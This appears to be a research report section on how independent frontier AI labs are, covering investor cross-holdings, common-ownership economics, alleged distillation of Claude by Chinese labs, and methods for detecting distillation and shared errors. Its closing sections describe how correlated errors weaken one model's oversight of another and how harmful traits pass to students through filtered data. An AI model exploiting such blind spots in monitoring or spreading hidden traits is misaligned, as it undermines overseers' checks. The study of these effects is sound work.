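| Investor | In OpenAI | In Anthropic | In other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion, paid by July 2026 (about 5%) | About 14.4%, or 23% with all notes converted | None known |
| Microsoft | About 24% in September 2026 | $1 billion of shares bought in November 2026, and up to $5 billion promised in late 2025 | None known |
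| Nvidia | $30 billion, announced in February 2026 | $10 billion of shares bought in November 2026, and up to $10 billion promised in late 2025 | xAI, now part of SpaceX |
| Google | None known | About 13.2% | Its own lab, and SpaceX shares first bought in 2015 |

Amazon bought its stake in OpenAI in 2026, paying $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and the last $21.3 billion after June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). 张, in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, relays a Financial Times report that this gave Amazon about 5%. At the February price, it would have been nearly 6%, since OpenAI was valued at $730 billion before the $110 billion round and so $840 billion after it (Newsmax, *OpenAI's $110B Round Draws Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank*, 2026). Amazon may have paid more for its later shares, or OpenAI may have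 issued more shares since.

The last $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI came with conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI* cited a report that OpenAI might first have to list its shares or reach an "AGI milestone". OpenAI did neither, but Amazon still paid. According to 张, Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI had renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft, which had considered suing over the Amazon deal. Microsoft's contract could therefore delay a rival's investment even though Microsoft had no power over OpenAI's board.

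Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27% after the October 2025 reorganisation to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Its stake in Anthropic is much smaller. The $1 billion of shares it bought in November is about 0.09% of the company. If Microsoft also paid the full $5 billion it promised in late 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at around $350 billion, that would add 1% to 1.5%.

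Google's holding in Anthropic has grown quickly. Fortune reports that Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, with $10 billion due immediately and the rest dependent on milestones. (Infobae dates the first $10 billion to 2024, probably by mistake.) In 2015, Google and the fund manager Fidelity together paid $1 billion for just under 10% of SpaceX. Later share sales and the merger with xAI will have diluted that stake, but if Google has kept its shares, it profits a little from Grok as well as from Claude and Gemini.

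In Anthropic's private placement in November, seven technology companies agreed to buy a total of $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares at the listing price. Observer lists Google and Nvidia at $10 billion each, AMD at $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron at $1 billion each, and TSMC's investment arm at $500 million. Google's purchase counts toward its April commitment, and AMD's counts toward a commitment it had made earlier.

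The placement ties Anthropic to its suppliers more than to its rivals. All seven buyers sell chips, memory, manufacturing or cloud services that Anthropic needs, and Google is the only one whose models rank near the top. Together they bought only about 2.3% of the company. A diagram of the holdings can make weak links look important. For example, AMD has given OpenAI the right to acquire up to about 10% of AMD if both companies meet certain targets. Because AMD bought only about 0.23% of Anthropic, the full 10% would give OpenAI an indirect claim on about 0.02% of Anthropic's profits.

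Investment funds overlap too, though the evidence for their stakes is mostly press reports rather than filings. Fidelity has invested in OpenAI and co-led Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, published in December 2025, named Fidelity only among OpenAI's main investors, and its lists for the two labs had no names in common. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor on OpenAI's list, co-led Anthropic's February 2026 round. A later Asianet Newsable table lists Sequoia Capital with $3 billion in Anthropic and Altimeter Capital with $2 billion, and both firms had backed OpenAI earlier. Sequoia and MGX had also invested in xAI.

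In China, Alibaba trains the Qwen models and by 2024 had invested in five other developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Alibaba reported paying about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot, a stake that later funding rounds have diluted. Tencent, which also trains its own models, has invested in several of the same labs, as have Chinese state funds.

### What a silent stake does to its owner

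Economists call a stake that carries no votes or other influence a silent financial interest. How much it weakens the holder's reason to compete depends on the size of the stake and on how many of the customers the holder loses go to the company it partly owns.

Suppose Google loses $100 of profit because customers leave Gemini, and $40 of that profit goes to Anthropic. The rest goes to other companies or disappears. With the 13.7% stake in Anthropic's amended filing, Google's share of Anthropic's gain is

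$$0.137 \times \$40 = \$5.48$$

so Google is $94.52 worse off instead of $100. (With the 13.2% estimated after the larger share sale, it gets back $5.28.) The stake reduces Google's reason to fight for those customers by about 5%, which seems too small to notice in most decisions. Under the same assumptions, Amazon would get back about $9 with its notes included. Alibaba would have got back $14 from Moonshot with its original 36%.

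Google owns shares in Anthropic, but Anthropic owns none in Google, so only Google gets something back when it loses customers to the other company.

Contracts can give a company a stronger financial interest in a rival than its shares do. Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, calculated that this was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox. Microsoft's OpenAI investments produced an accounting gain of $207 million in the same quarter. Part of the $10 billion is a share of OpenAI's sales, reportedly 20%, though neither company has confirmed that figure. If it is right, then until the payments reach their cap, Microsoft gets back $20 whenever a customer moves $100 of spending from Microsoft's own AI products to OpenAI's, on top of any gain from its 24% stake.

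The calculation is different for a decision about safety. Suppose Google's engineers find a serious flaw in Claude, and publishing it would lower Anthropic's share price by 10% from the listing price. Google would lose about $15 billion on its shares. Amazon, in the same position, would lose about $29 billion, counting its notes. Those are large losses to weigh against whatever a rival gains from embarrassing Anthropic, though Google's would be only about 0.4% of Alphabet's market value, and an engineer who reports a flaw probably isn't thinking about Alphabet's portfolio. Google could also report the flaw to Anthropic privately, which would protect users and the shares. The stake would matter most if Anthropic refused to fix the flaw and public pressure was the only remedy left.

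### Common owners with votes

Suppose a fund owns voting shares in two rival labs. Each lab's managers want to keep their shareholders happy, and the fund gains little from a price war between the two labs. The managers may therefore give some weight to the rival's profits, even if nobody from the fund asks them to.

The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop put this idea into a formula in 2000. They started from the standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. Two companies with 50% each give $50^2 + 50^2 = 5{,}000$, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Their modified index, the MHHI, also counts pairs of different companies:

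$$\text{MHHI} = \sum_j \sum_k s_j s_k \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\,\beta_{ik}}{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\,\beta_{ij}}$$

Here $s_j$ is company $j$'s market share, $\beta_{ik}$ is investor $i$'s share of company $k$'s profits, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is investor $i$'s degree of control over company $j$. The fraction on the right is the weight that company $j$'s managers give to a dollar of company $k$'s profit, relative to a dollar of $j$'s own profit. The terms in which $j$ and $k$ are the same company have a weight of 1 and add up to the ordinary HHI, and the remaining terms are the addition from common ownership.

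Take the two invented developers again, Alder and Birch, with half the market each. A fund owns 10% of both, and a different founder owns the other 90% of each. If control is proportional to votes, each company gives the other's profit a weight of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 0.012$$

and the index rises by only about 61 points, from 5,000 to 5,061.

But if the other 90% of each company belongs to thousands of small shareholders, none of whom owns shares in both, the term $0.9 \times 0.9$ shrinks almost to zero. The weight then approaches 1 and the index approaches 10,000, the same as for a monopoly. It is hard to believe that a fund with a tenth of the shares could have this effect. The result depends on assuming that managers almost completely ignore small shareholders, even when those shareholders together own 90% of the company.

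If the fund's shares carry no votes and the fund has no other influence, its $\gamma$ is zero in both companies. Every product in the numerator that involves the fund is then zero, so the fund adds nothing to the index, however large its claim on profits.

Google's stake in Anthropic still adds something, because Google runs a competing lab. Google has no control over Anthropic, so Anthropic's managers give no weight to Google's profits. But Google controls its own lab, and if we treat it as that lab's sole owner, it gives Anthropic's profits a weight of 0.137. If each lab had 30% of the market, the stake would add $30 \times 30 \times 0.137 \approx 123$ points, compared with 1,800 for a full merger.

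Common owners have little formal control over the three leading labs. Founder LLC holds 50.1% of the general vote at Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have just over half the votes at Alphabet. If $\gamma$ is measured with the Shapley-Shubik index and each controlling party is treated as one voter, $\gamma$ is zero for every other shareholder. If $\gamma$ is proportional to votes, it is positive for index funds at Alphabet, and soon at Anthropic as well. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that Anthropic's shares should quickly join indexes such as the Nasdaq 100. Funds that track the index would then have to buy them alongside Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft.

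### Airlines, cereals and drug companies

The best-known study of common ownership is *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu. They studied ticket prices on American airline routes from 2001 to 2014, when the same large fund managers owned shares in most of the airlines. They compared each route with itself over time and found that fares rose when common ownership of its airlines rose, as measured by the common-ownership part of the MHHI. They estimated that common ownership raised fares by about 3% to 7% on the average route.

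A fund might buy airline shares because it expects fares to rise, so a correlation doesn't prove that the shareholding raised the fares. Azar and colleagues therefore also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors. The deal combined two large portfolios for reasons largely unrelated to airlines, but it changed common ownership more on some routes than on others. They again found higher fares where common ownership had increased more.

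In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the evidence. The MHHI multiplies ownership by market shares, and market shares respond to many things that also affect fares. For example, if one airline's service on a route becomes more popular, its fares and market share may both rise even if its owners stay the same. Dennis and colleagues separated the parts of the index and found that the correlation with fares came from market shares, not from ownership or control.

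Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson avoided the index in their 2021 study of breakfast cereals. They estimated how shoppers respond to prices, then worked out what producers' costs would have been under two theories: that each company maximises only its own profits, or that it also gives weight to the profits of rivals with the same shareholders. A wrong theory tends to imply costs that move with things that shouldn't affect them, such as changes in a rival's products. They found that common ownership could have raised prices substantially if managers had behaved as the second theory predicts, but the data fitted the first theory better.

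The airline dispute is mainly about whether the index can separate ownership from everything else that moves market shares. The cereal study doesn't have that problem, but it relies on a model of demand and covers a different industry, so it can't show that Azar and colleagues were wrong about airlines. All three studies also have to assume how shareholdings turn into control. In a companion study of large American companies, Backus and colleagues calculated that the average weight a company puts on a rival's profit should have risen from 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. If managers valued a dollar of a rival's profit at 70 cents, competition among large companies would have nearly vanished. More likely, managers give rivals' profits much less weight than the formula predicts.

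Drug development is a closer parallel to AI. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2023), Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor examined young pharmaceutical companies and their venture capital investors. When one company made progress on a drug, a company with a competing project was more likely to hold that project back if the two shared an investor. This saves the investor money on duplicate research, and patients may lose little if the leading drug works. But if it fails, the alternative is further behind than it would have been.

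### How much carries over to AI labs

Venture investors in young drug companies often sit on the board and decide whether a project gets its next payment. No shared investor has that much power over OpenAI or Anthropic today. The drug study is therefore a better guide to smaller labs, where a lead investor might refuse to fund one lab's frontier model because another company it has invested in is already ahead.

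The evidence from prices is of limited use for the largest labs. Airlines have set fares on thousands of routes for years, and the competitors and their owners vary by route. Only a handful of AI labs make frontier release decisions, and each makes a few a year. Outsiders rarely learn about a release that a lab considered and delayed. With so few cases, nobody could separate the effect of a shared investor from the effects of new chips, a security incident or a rival's launch.

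OpenAI and Anthropic still appear to compete hard. OpenAI cut the price of two models on 30 July 2026, PYMNTS reported, a day before Amazon disclosed that it had finished paying for its OpenAI shares. But one price cut is weak evidence of what prices would have been without the common investors, and Amazon, with about 5% of OpenAI, probably couldn't have prevented the cut.

An investor in both labs may still favor one over the other. If OpenAI takes $100 of profit from Anthropic, Amazon loses about $23 through its Anthropic shares and notes and gains about $5 through OpenAI. Microsoft would gain more through OpenAI than it would lose through Anthropic. Both investors would gain from higher prices at the two labs, but they would disagree about which lab should win a customer.

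Common ownership may not make labs less safe. An accident at one lab could lead governments to restrict all of them. Investors with shares in several labs would lose more from this than those with shares in only one, so they might press every lab to test longer. But Nvidia also sells more chips when labs race, and this could easily outweigh any incentive for caution from its shares in them.

Common owners might push rivals toward a social goal, as a lawsuit over coal illustrates. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, without finding that the allegations were true. A group of investors that pressed several AI labs to delay their models might face a similar lawsuit.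 If the pressure worked, the labs would be less independent of each other, whether or not the delay was wise.

Nvidia could also treat labs differently depending on whether it owns shares in them. Shishene Jing, who worked on the FTC's AI inquiry and owns Nvidia and Microsoft stock, argues that Nvidia has an incentive to favour labs it partly owns when chips are scarce, though she knows of no public evidence that it has done so. She also argues that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require this favouritism, which seems too strong. American directors have wide discretion over business strategy, and neglected customers might move to Google's or Amazon's chips. Nvidia has more reason to disfavour a lab in which it owns nothing, but little reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. At the prices it agreed to in 2026, it was buying about 3.6% of OpenAI and 0.9% of Anthropic, so moving $100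 of value from Anthropic to OpenAI would earn it less than $3.

### Shared information and requests for exclusivity

An investor that learns the plans of two labs can make them behave alike without intending to. Amazon is well placed to do this with OpenAI and Anthropic. It trains and sells its own models, rents compute to both labs, and had consultation rights at Anthropic when the CMA examined them. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon and OpenAI are also jointly developing models for Amazon's products and software for running AI agents. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its reliance on a few partners could "give rise to conflicts of interest", according to Business Standard.

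Supplying compute to a lab can reveal more about it than owning its shares. Jing points out that a provider can learn when a customer plans its training runs and how heavily it uses the chips. Confidentiality clauses and separate teams can limit what reaches the provider's own researchers, but an executive who oversees the relationships with two labs still knows one lab's launch date when discussing the other's. The American ban on shared directors doesn't apply if the investor has no seat on either board.

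Labs have tried to restrict these overlaps. In October 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its new funding round not to back five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman later denied under oath that there was a general ban, but said that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors. Such a rule lets an investor profit from both labs but makes it harder to carry one lab's plans to the other.

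A complete ban would do more for incentive independence, because no investor would profit from both labs. It could also reduce the number of labs, since a newcomer would have trouble raising money if the richest investors had all committed to other labs. Established labs would have trouble raising money too. OpenAI raised its $110 billion in February 2026 from just three investors, and two of them, Amazon and Nvidia, now own shares in Anthropic.

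## What tests on models show about distillation and shared errors

Anthropic alleges that the Chinese lab DeepSeek used Claude's answers to improve its own models. If that is right, the two labs' models may share mistakes, even though the labs are about as separate in ownership and contracts as two AI developers can be. Neither is known to hold shares in the other, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

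### How a student model learns from a teacher

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one. To distil a rival's model, the teacher, a lab sends it many questions, collects the answers and discards the bad ones. It then trains its own model, the student, to make the remaining text more probable. For a question $x$ and a teacher's answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training lowers the loss

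$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the student's probability for the token that the teacher actually wrote. A token to which the student gave 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, and one to which it gave 50% adds only 0.7. Each training step adjusts the student's parameters slightly to bring the total down.

A teacher's answers are most valuable when they include its reasoning. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines reasoning distillation as training in which the student imitates the teacher's worked steps as well as its final answer. This lets a lab start from solutions that somebody else's model has already found. Without a teacher, the lab's own model has to attempt hard problems repeatedly and learn from the few attempts that succeed.

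The training loss treats every token alike, so the student model picks up the teacher's habits along with its skills. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusual characters far more often than other models do, and that students trained on their text pick up the habit. Students can pick up mistakes in the same way. A lab can use a program to check answers in mathematics and filter out the wrong ones, but mistaken beliefs about history and security flaws in working code are much harder to filter out.

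A teacher can also influence a student without supplying text to copy. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. In this kind of training, the student generates its own answers and becomes more likely to produce whatever the teacher scores highly. If the teacher does not detect some kind of error, the training does not penalise the student for making it.

### What Anthropic and the US government allege

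In February 2026, Anthropic accused MiniMax (over 13 million exchanges), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000) of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges in total. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had made another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June.

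Anthropic's September account was much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven accused labs: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives volumes for five of them, but over periods of very different lengths, so the last column of the table divides each volume by the number of days in its period.

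| Lab | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's daily rate is more than three times Moonshot's, although its total is only about half as large. The short periods may have been unusually busy, so extrapolating from them to a full year would be a mistake.

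These numbers count exchanges with Claude, not training examples. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, Moonshot's model. Anthropic put this at about 300,000 requests in ten days and said that DeepSeek did something similar. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Moonshot could also have kept the answers for training. If the claim is true, a customer who checked Claude's answer against Kimi's may sometimes have been comparing two answers from Claude.

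The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It claims that they have distilled versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of how they develop models. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation in a submission to a House committee, which Just Security described. It has also accused Moonshot, as Ruberry reported on 30 September in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

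Some details in the advisory can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. The list may combine several versions of V3, some of them later. The main accusation could still be true, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the advisory for which model was distilled to train which.

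The advisory also says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. By contrast, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and Infobae says Zhipu tried Fable and gave up. Anthropic's report covers selected cases, so the two accounts may be compatible.

All the accusers have an interest in the matter. Anthropic competes with these labs and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and it argues in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions. Its evidence is private logs. It says it traced the requests with high confidence, in Moonshot's case partly because their metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. If this is accurate, it shows who sent the requests, but an outsider would still need evidence from inside the Chinese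 labs, or from their models, to know what the labs did with the responses.

### What the accused say

The accused companies have said very little in public. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Alibaba hadn't answered the state-run Global Times when the paper reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

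China's Commerce Ministry has called the accusations against Chinese developers baseless, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It describes distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and says American developers have themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. If this is true, the complaint about double standards is fair, but the labs are even less independent, because the dependence runs in both directions.

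Independent researchers have raised doubts too. In July, a White House official claimed that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the claim, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Jernite, Chen and colleagues object in a draft report, *China's AI Policies*, that American companies' own figures show only minimal access by the developers they accuse, citing those for DeepSeek.

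The draft's objection is reasonable for February, since DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were under 1% of the total and a model like DeepSeek-V3 learns most of what it knows from trillions of tokens of other text. But a small amount of good reasoning data can improve a model substantially at the end of training. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) reports that an existing 32-billion-parameter model surpassed OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics after training on just 1,000 questions with a teacher model's reasoning. So 150,000 exchanges could have had a large effect or almost none, depending on what they contained. The draft covers policy only up to May 2026, and its objection doesn't address the September figure, which is 80 times larger. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much of that went into training.

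### A head start or a continuing need

If Anthropic completely cut off a lab that distills its models, the lab's existing models would keep their skills, because those are stored in their parameters. Later models would be affected, and how much would depend on how fast the lab can improve by itself.

Suppose the frontier rises by 14 points a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and a distilling lab has stayed 8 points behind. If the lab could also gain 14 points a year alone, distillation gave it a head start, and it would stay 8 points behind after losing access to frontier models. If it could gain only 9, the gap would grow to 13 points within a year. The lab's scores before it lost access would be the same in both cases.

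A lab that needs fresh answers from a rival's model lacks operating independence, and the rival never agreed to supply them. The lab also could replace that rival only for a while. If Anthropic stopped developing Claude, a lab that improved mainly by distilling Claude would soon run out of better answers to learn from.

The best public evidence that a lab can have a continuing need to distill another lab's models comes from Anthropic's account of MiniMax. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax apparently wanted the newest answers available, but this doesn't show that it would have fallen behind without them, because a lab may accept free or nearly free help that it doesn't need.

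Labs with several teacher models are also less affected by losing access to one. The advisory names models from four American developers. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so nobody can cut off Moonshot's access to the copy on its own computers.

The next year may provide a rough test of how much the Chinese labs depended on Claude. Anthropic claimed in October that new safeguards had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect, EconoTimes reports. If the labs depended heavily on Claude, they should fall further behind. It's too early to tell whether they have, because although the best open model's gap to the leader widened when Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, most or all of that change came from the new tests. Chip shortages could also widen the gap, and training on answers from other American models could keep it narrow.

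### Can a test on the model prove distillation?

Since company logs are private, several research groups have tried to find traces of distillation in the student model. The simplest approach is to check whether its answers resemble the suspected teacher's. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, gave the same questions to a dozen models and had another model rate how closely each answer matched GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, close to the 4.24 scored by an earlier version of GPT-4o. Gemini scored 3.88, Claude 3.74 and Meta's Llama 3.63.

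The same researchers also searched automatically for prompts that made a model misstate its identity, for instance by claiming to be Claude. Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-V3 and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none.

Neither result proves distillation. The web contains many conversations with ChatGPT, so a lab could train on them without sending OpenAI a question, and its model might then write like ChatGPT and sometimes claim to be it. Passing an identity test doesn't rule out distillation either. Lee and colleagues found that the raw version of a large Llama model misidentified itself in 29% of attempts, compared with 25% for DeepSeek-V3, while the version of Llama trained to follow instructions did so in only 8%. That extra training teaches a model its own name, but it presumably doesn't remove what the model learned from other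 models' text.

Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, improved on this in July 2026 by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, they measure

$$\text{score} = L_{\text{earlier}} - L_{\text{suspect}}$$

where $L$ is each model's average loss per token on the teacher's text. Say the suspect has a loss of 1.2 on text from teacher A and 1.1 on text from teacher B. B looks like the better match. But if the earlier version had losses of 1.6 and 1.2, then the suspect has improved by 0.4 on A's text and by only 0.1 on B's, which makes A the more likely teacher. B's text may simply be easy to predict.

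To test the method, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students from four small models, using three teachers and two sets of questions, and kept the 19 that had improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates every time. Without each student's earlier version for comparison, the same measure was right for 29% of one teacher's students and for none of the other two teachers' students.

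Those students had between 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Each learned from a single teacher in the last stage of training, whereas a commercial model may learn from several teachers at several stages. Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to real models and found, for example, that DeepSeek-R1 was the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which they present as evidence of a potential link. But many of the candidate teachers may have learned from one another, so the match could also come from a teacher that R1 and QwQ shared.

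*A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, October 2026) comes closer to a result a court could use. Chen and Du trained 100 copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, 50 on the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 50 on ordinary reference answers to the same questions. These copies, called shadow models, show how distilled and independent models would each behave. If a suspect model predicts the teacher's reasoning better than all 50 independent copies do, the test gives a p-value of $1/51$, or about 0.02. An independently trained model would score this high at most about one time in fifty.

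In this study, single questions were nearly useless for telling distilled models from independent ones, because the two groups overlapped heavily on each question. Adding up the evidence from 500 questions separated the groups completely, and the test identified every distilled model without flagging any independent ones. Paraphrasing the teacher's text before training weakened the signal, but it remained detectable.

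Applying the test to a model like Kimi K3 would be much harder. The auditor would have to train dozens of shadow models of a similar size, starting from the model as it was before the alleged distillation and following the same training procedure. Outsiders usually have neither the earlier model nor the details of the procedure. The auditor would also need questions that were in the suspect model's training data. Anthropic might be able to supply those from its logs. A test that combined the logs with the model's published weights would therefore be stronger than one that used either alone, but no such test of a commercial frontier model has appeared.

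Zhang and colleagues worked with larger students, up to 32 billion parameters. Their method estimates whether a question was in a model's distillation data by measuring the model's confidence as it generates an answer. Given one question that was in the data and one that wasn't, it ranked the first as more likely to be included 92% of the time for the largest student. However, it doesn't identify the teacher. So far, no method has determined whether one commercial frontier model was distilled from another.

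### Counting shared errors

Two models that make the same mistakes are a poor check on each other, whether or not distillation is the cause. Measuring shared errors is easier than proving distillation, because it requires only both models' answers to the same questions.

Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two good models agree mostly by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by calculating how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For questions with $k$ options, and models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, a simplified version that looks only at the chosen answers is

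$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of agreement. The first part of $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. A $\kappa$ of 0 means no more agreement than independence would produce, and a $\kappa$ of 1 means that the models always agree. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

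The table shows three invented pairs of models answering 300 questions with four options each.

| | Strong, independent | Weaker, independent | Weaker, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Both right | 243 | 147 | 180 |
| Only one right | 54 | 126 | 60 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Raw agreement | 81% | 52% | 76% |
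| $\kappa$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The strong pair has the highest raw agreement but no dependence. In the last pair, each model is wrong on 90 questions, and on 48 of them the other model gives the same wrong answer. A user who relied on the second model to catch the first one's mistakes would be falsely reassured on 53% of them, compared with 10% for the weaker independent pair.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong choices on four-option questions would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same design, shared more errors than others. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even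 when their companies and designs differed.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge gives higher marks to models similar to itself, even after accounting for how good those models are. These findings weaken the hope that one lab's model could supervise another's, at least if both are near the frontier.

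I should be careful here not to overstate dependence, since some of the shared errors come from the tests.

Some questions mislead almost all models and people. Some benchmarks also have wrong answers in their answer keys, so two models that are both right appear to share an error. Neither $\kappa$ nor the 60% figure corrects for these problems. Accurate models get most of the easy questions right, so misleading questions and faulty keys probably account for a larger share of their remaining errors.

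Models also give similar answers to questions with no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and compared the answers of more than 70 models. When they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Jiang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause, but they suggest that labs may share sources of training data or train on text that other models produced.

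Shared data could plausibly explain much of this. Labs collect text from the same public web, buy examples from some of the same contractors and tune their models against the same tests.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering a teacher model's answers doesn't always stop its traits from passing to the student. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything other than plain numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that gave harmful advice sometimes gave harmful advice too.

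A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher's training then moves its parameters by a small amount $\Delta_T$. To a good approximation, this changes its outputs by $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how outputs respond to parameters. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves in the direction $J^\top J \Delta_T$. The overlap between the two movements is

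$$\Delta_T \cdot J^\top J \Delta_T = \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it usually moves towards it, whatever the outputs are about. The argument fails if the two models started from different parameters, because the difference between their outputs is then no longer $J\Delta_T$.

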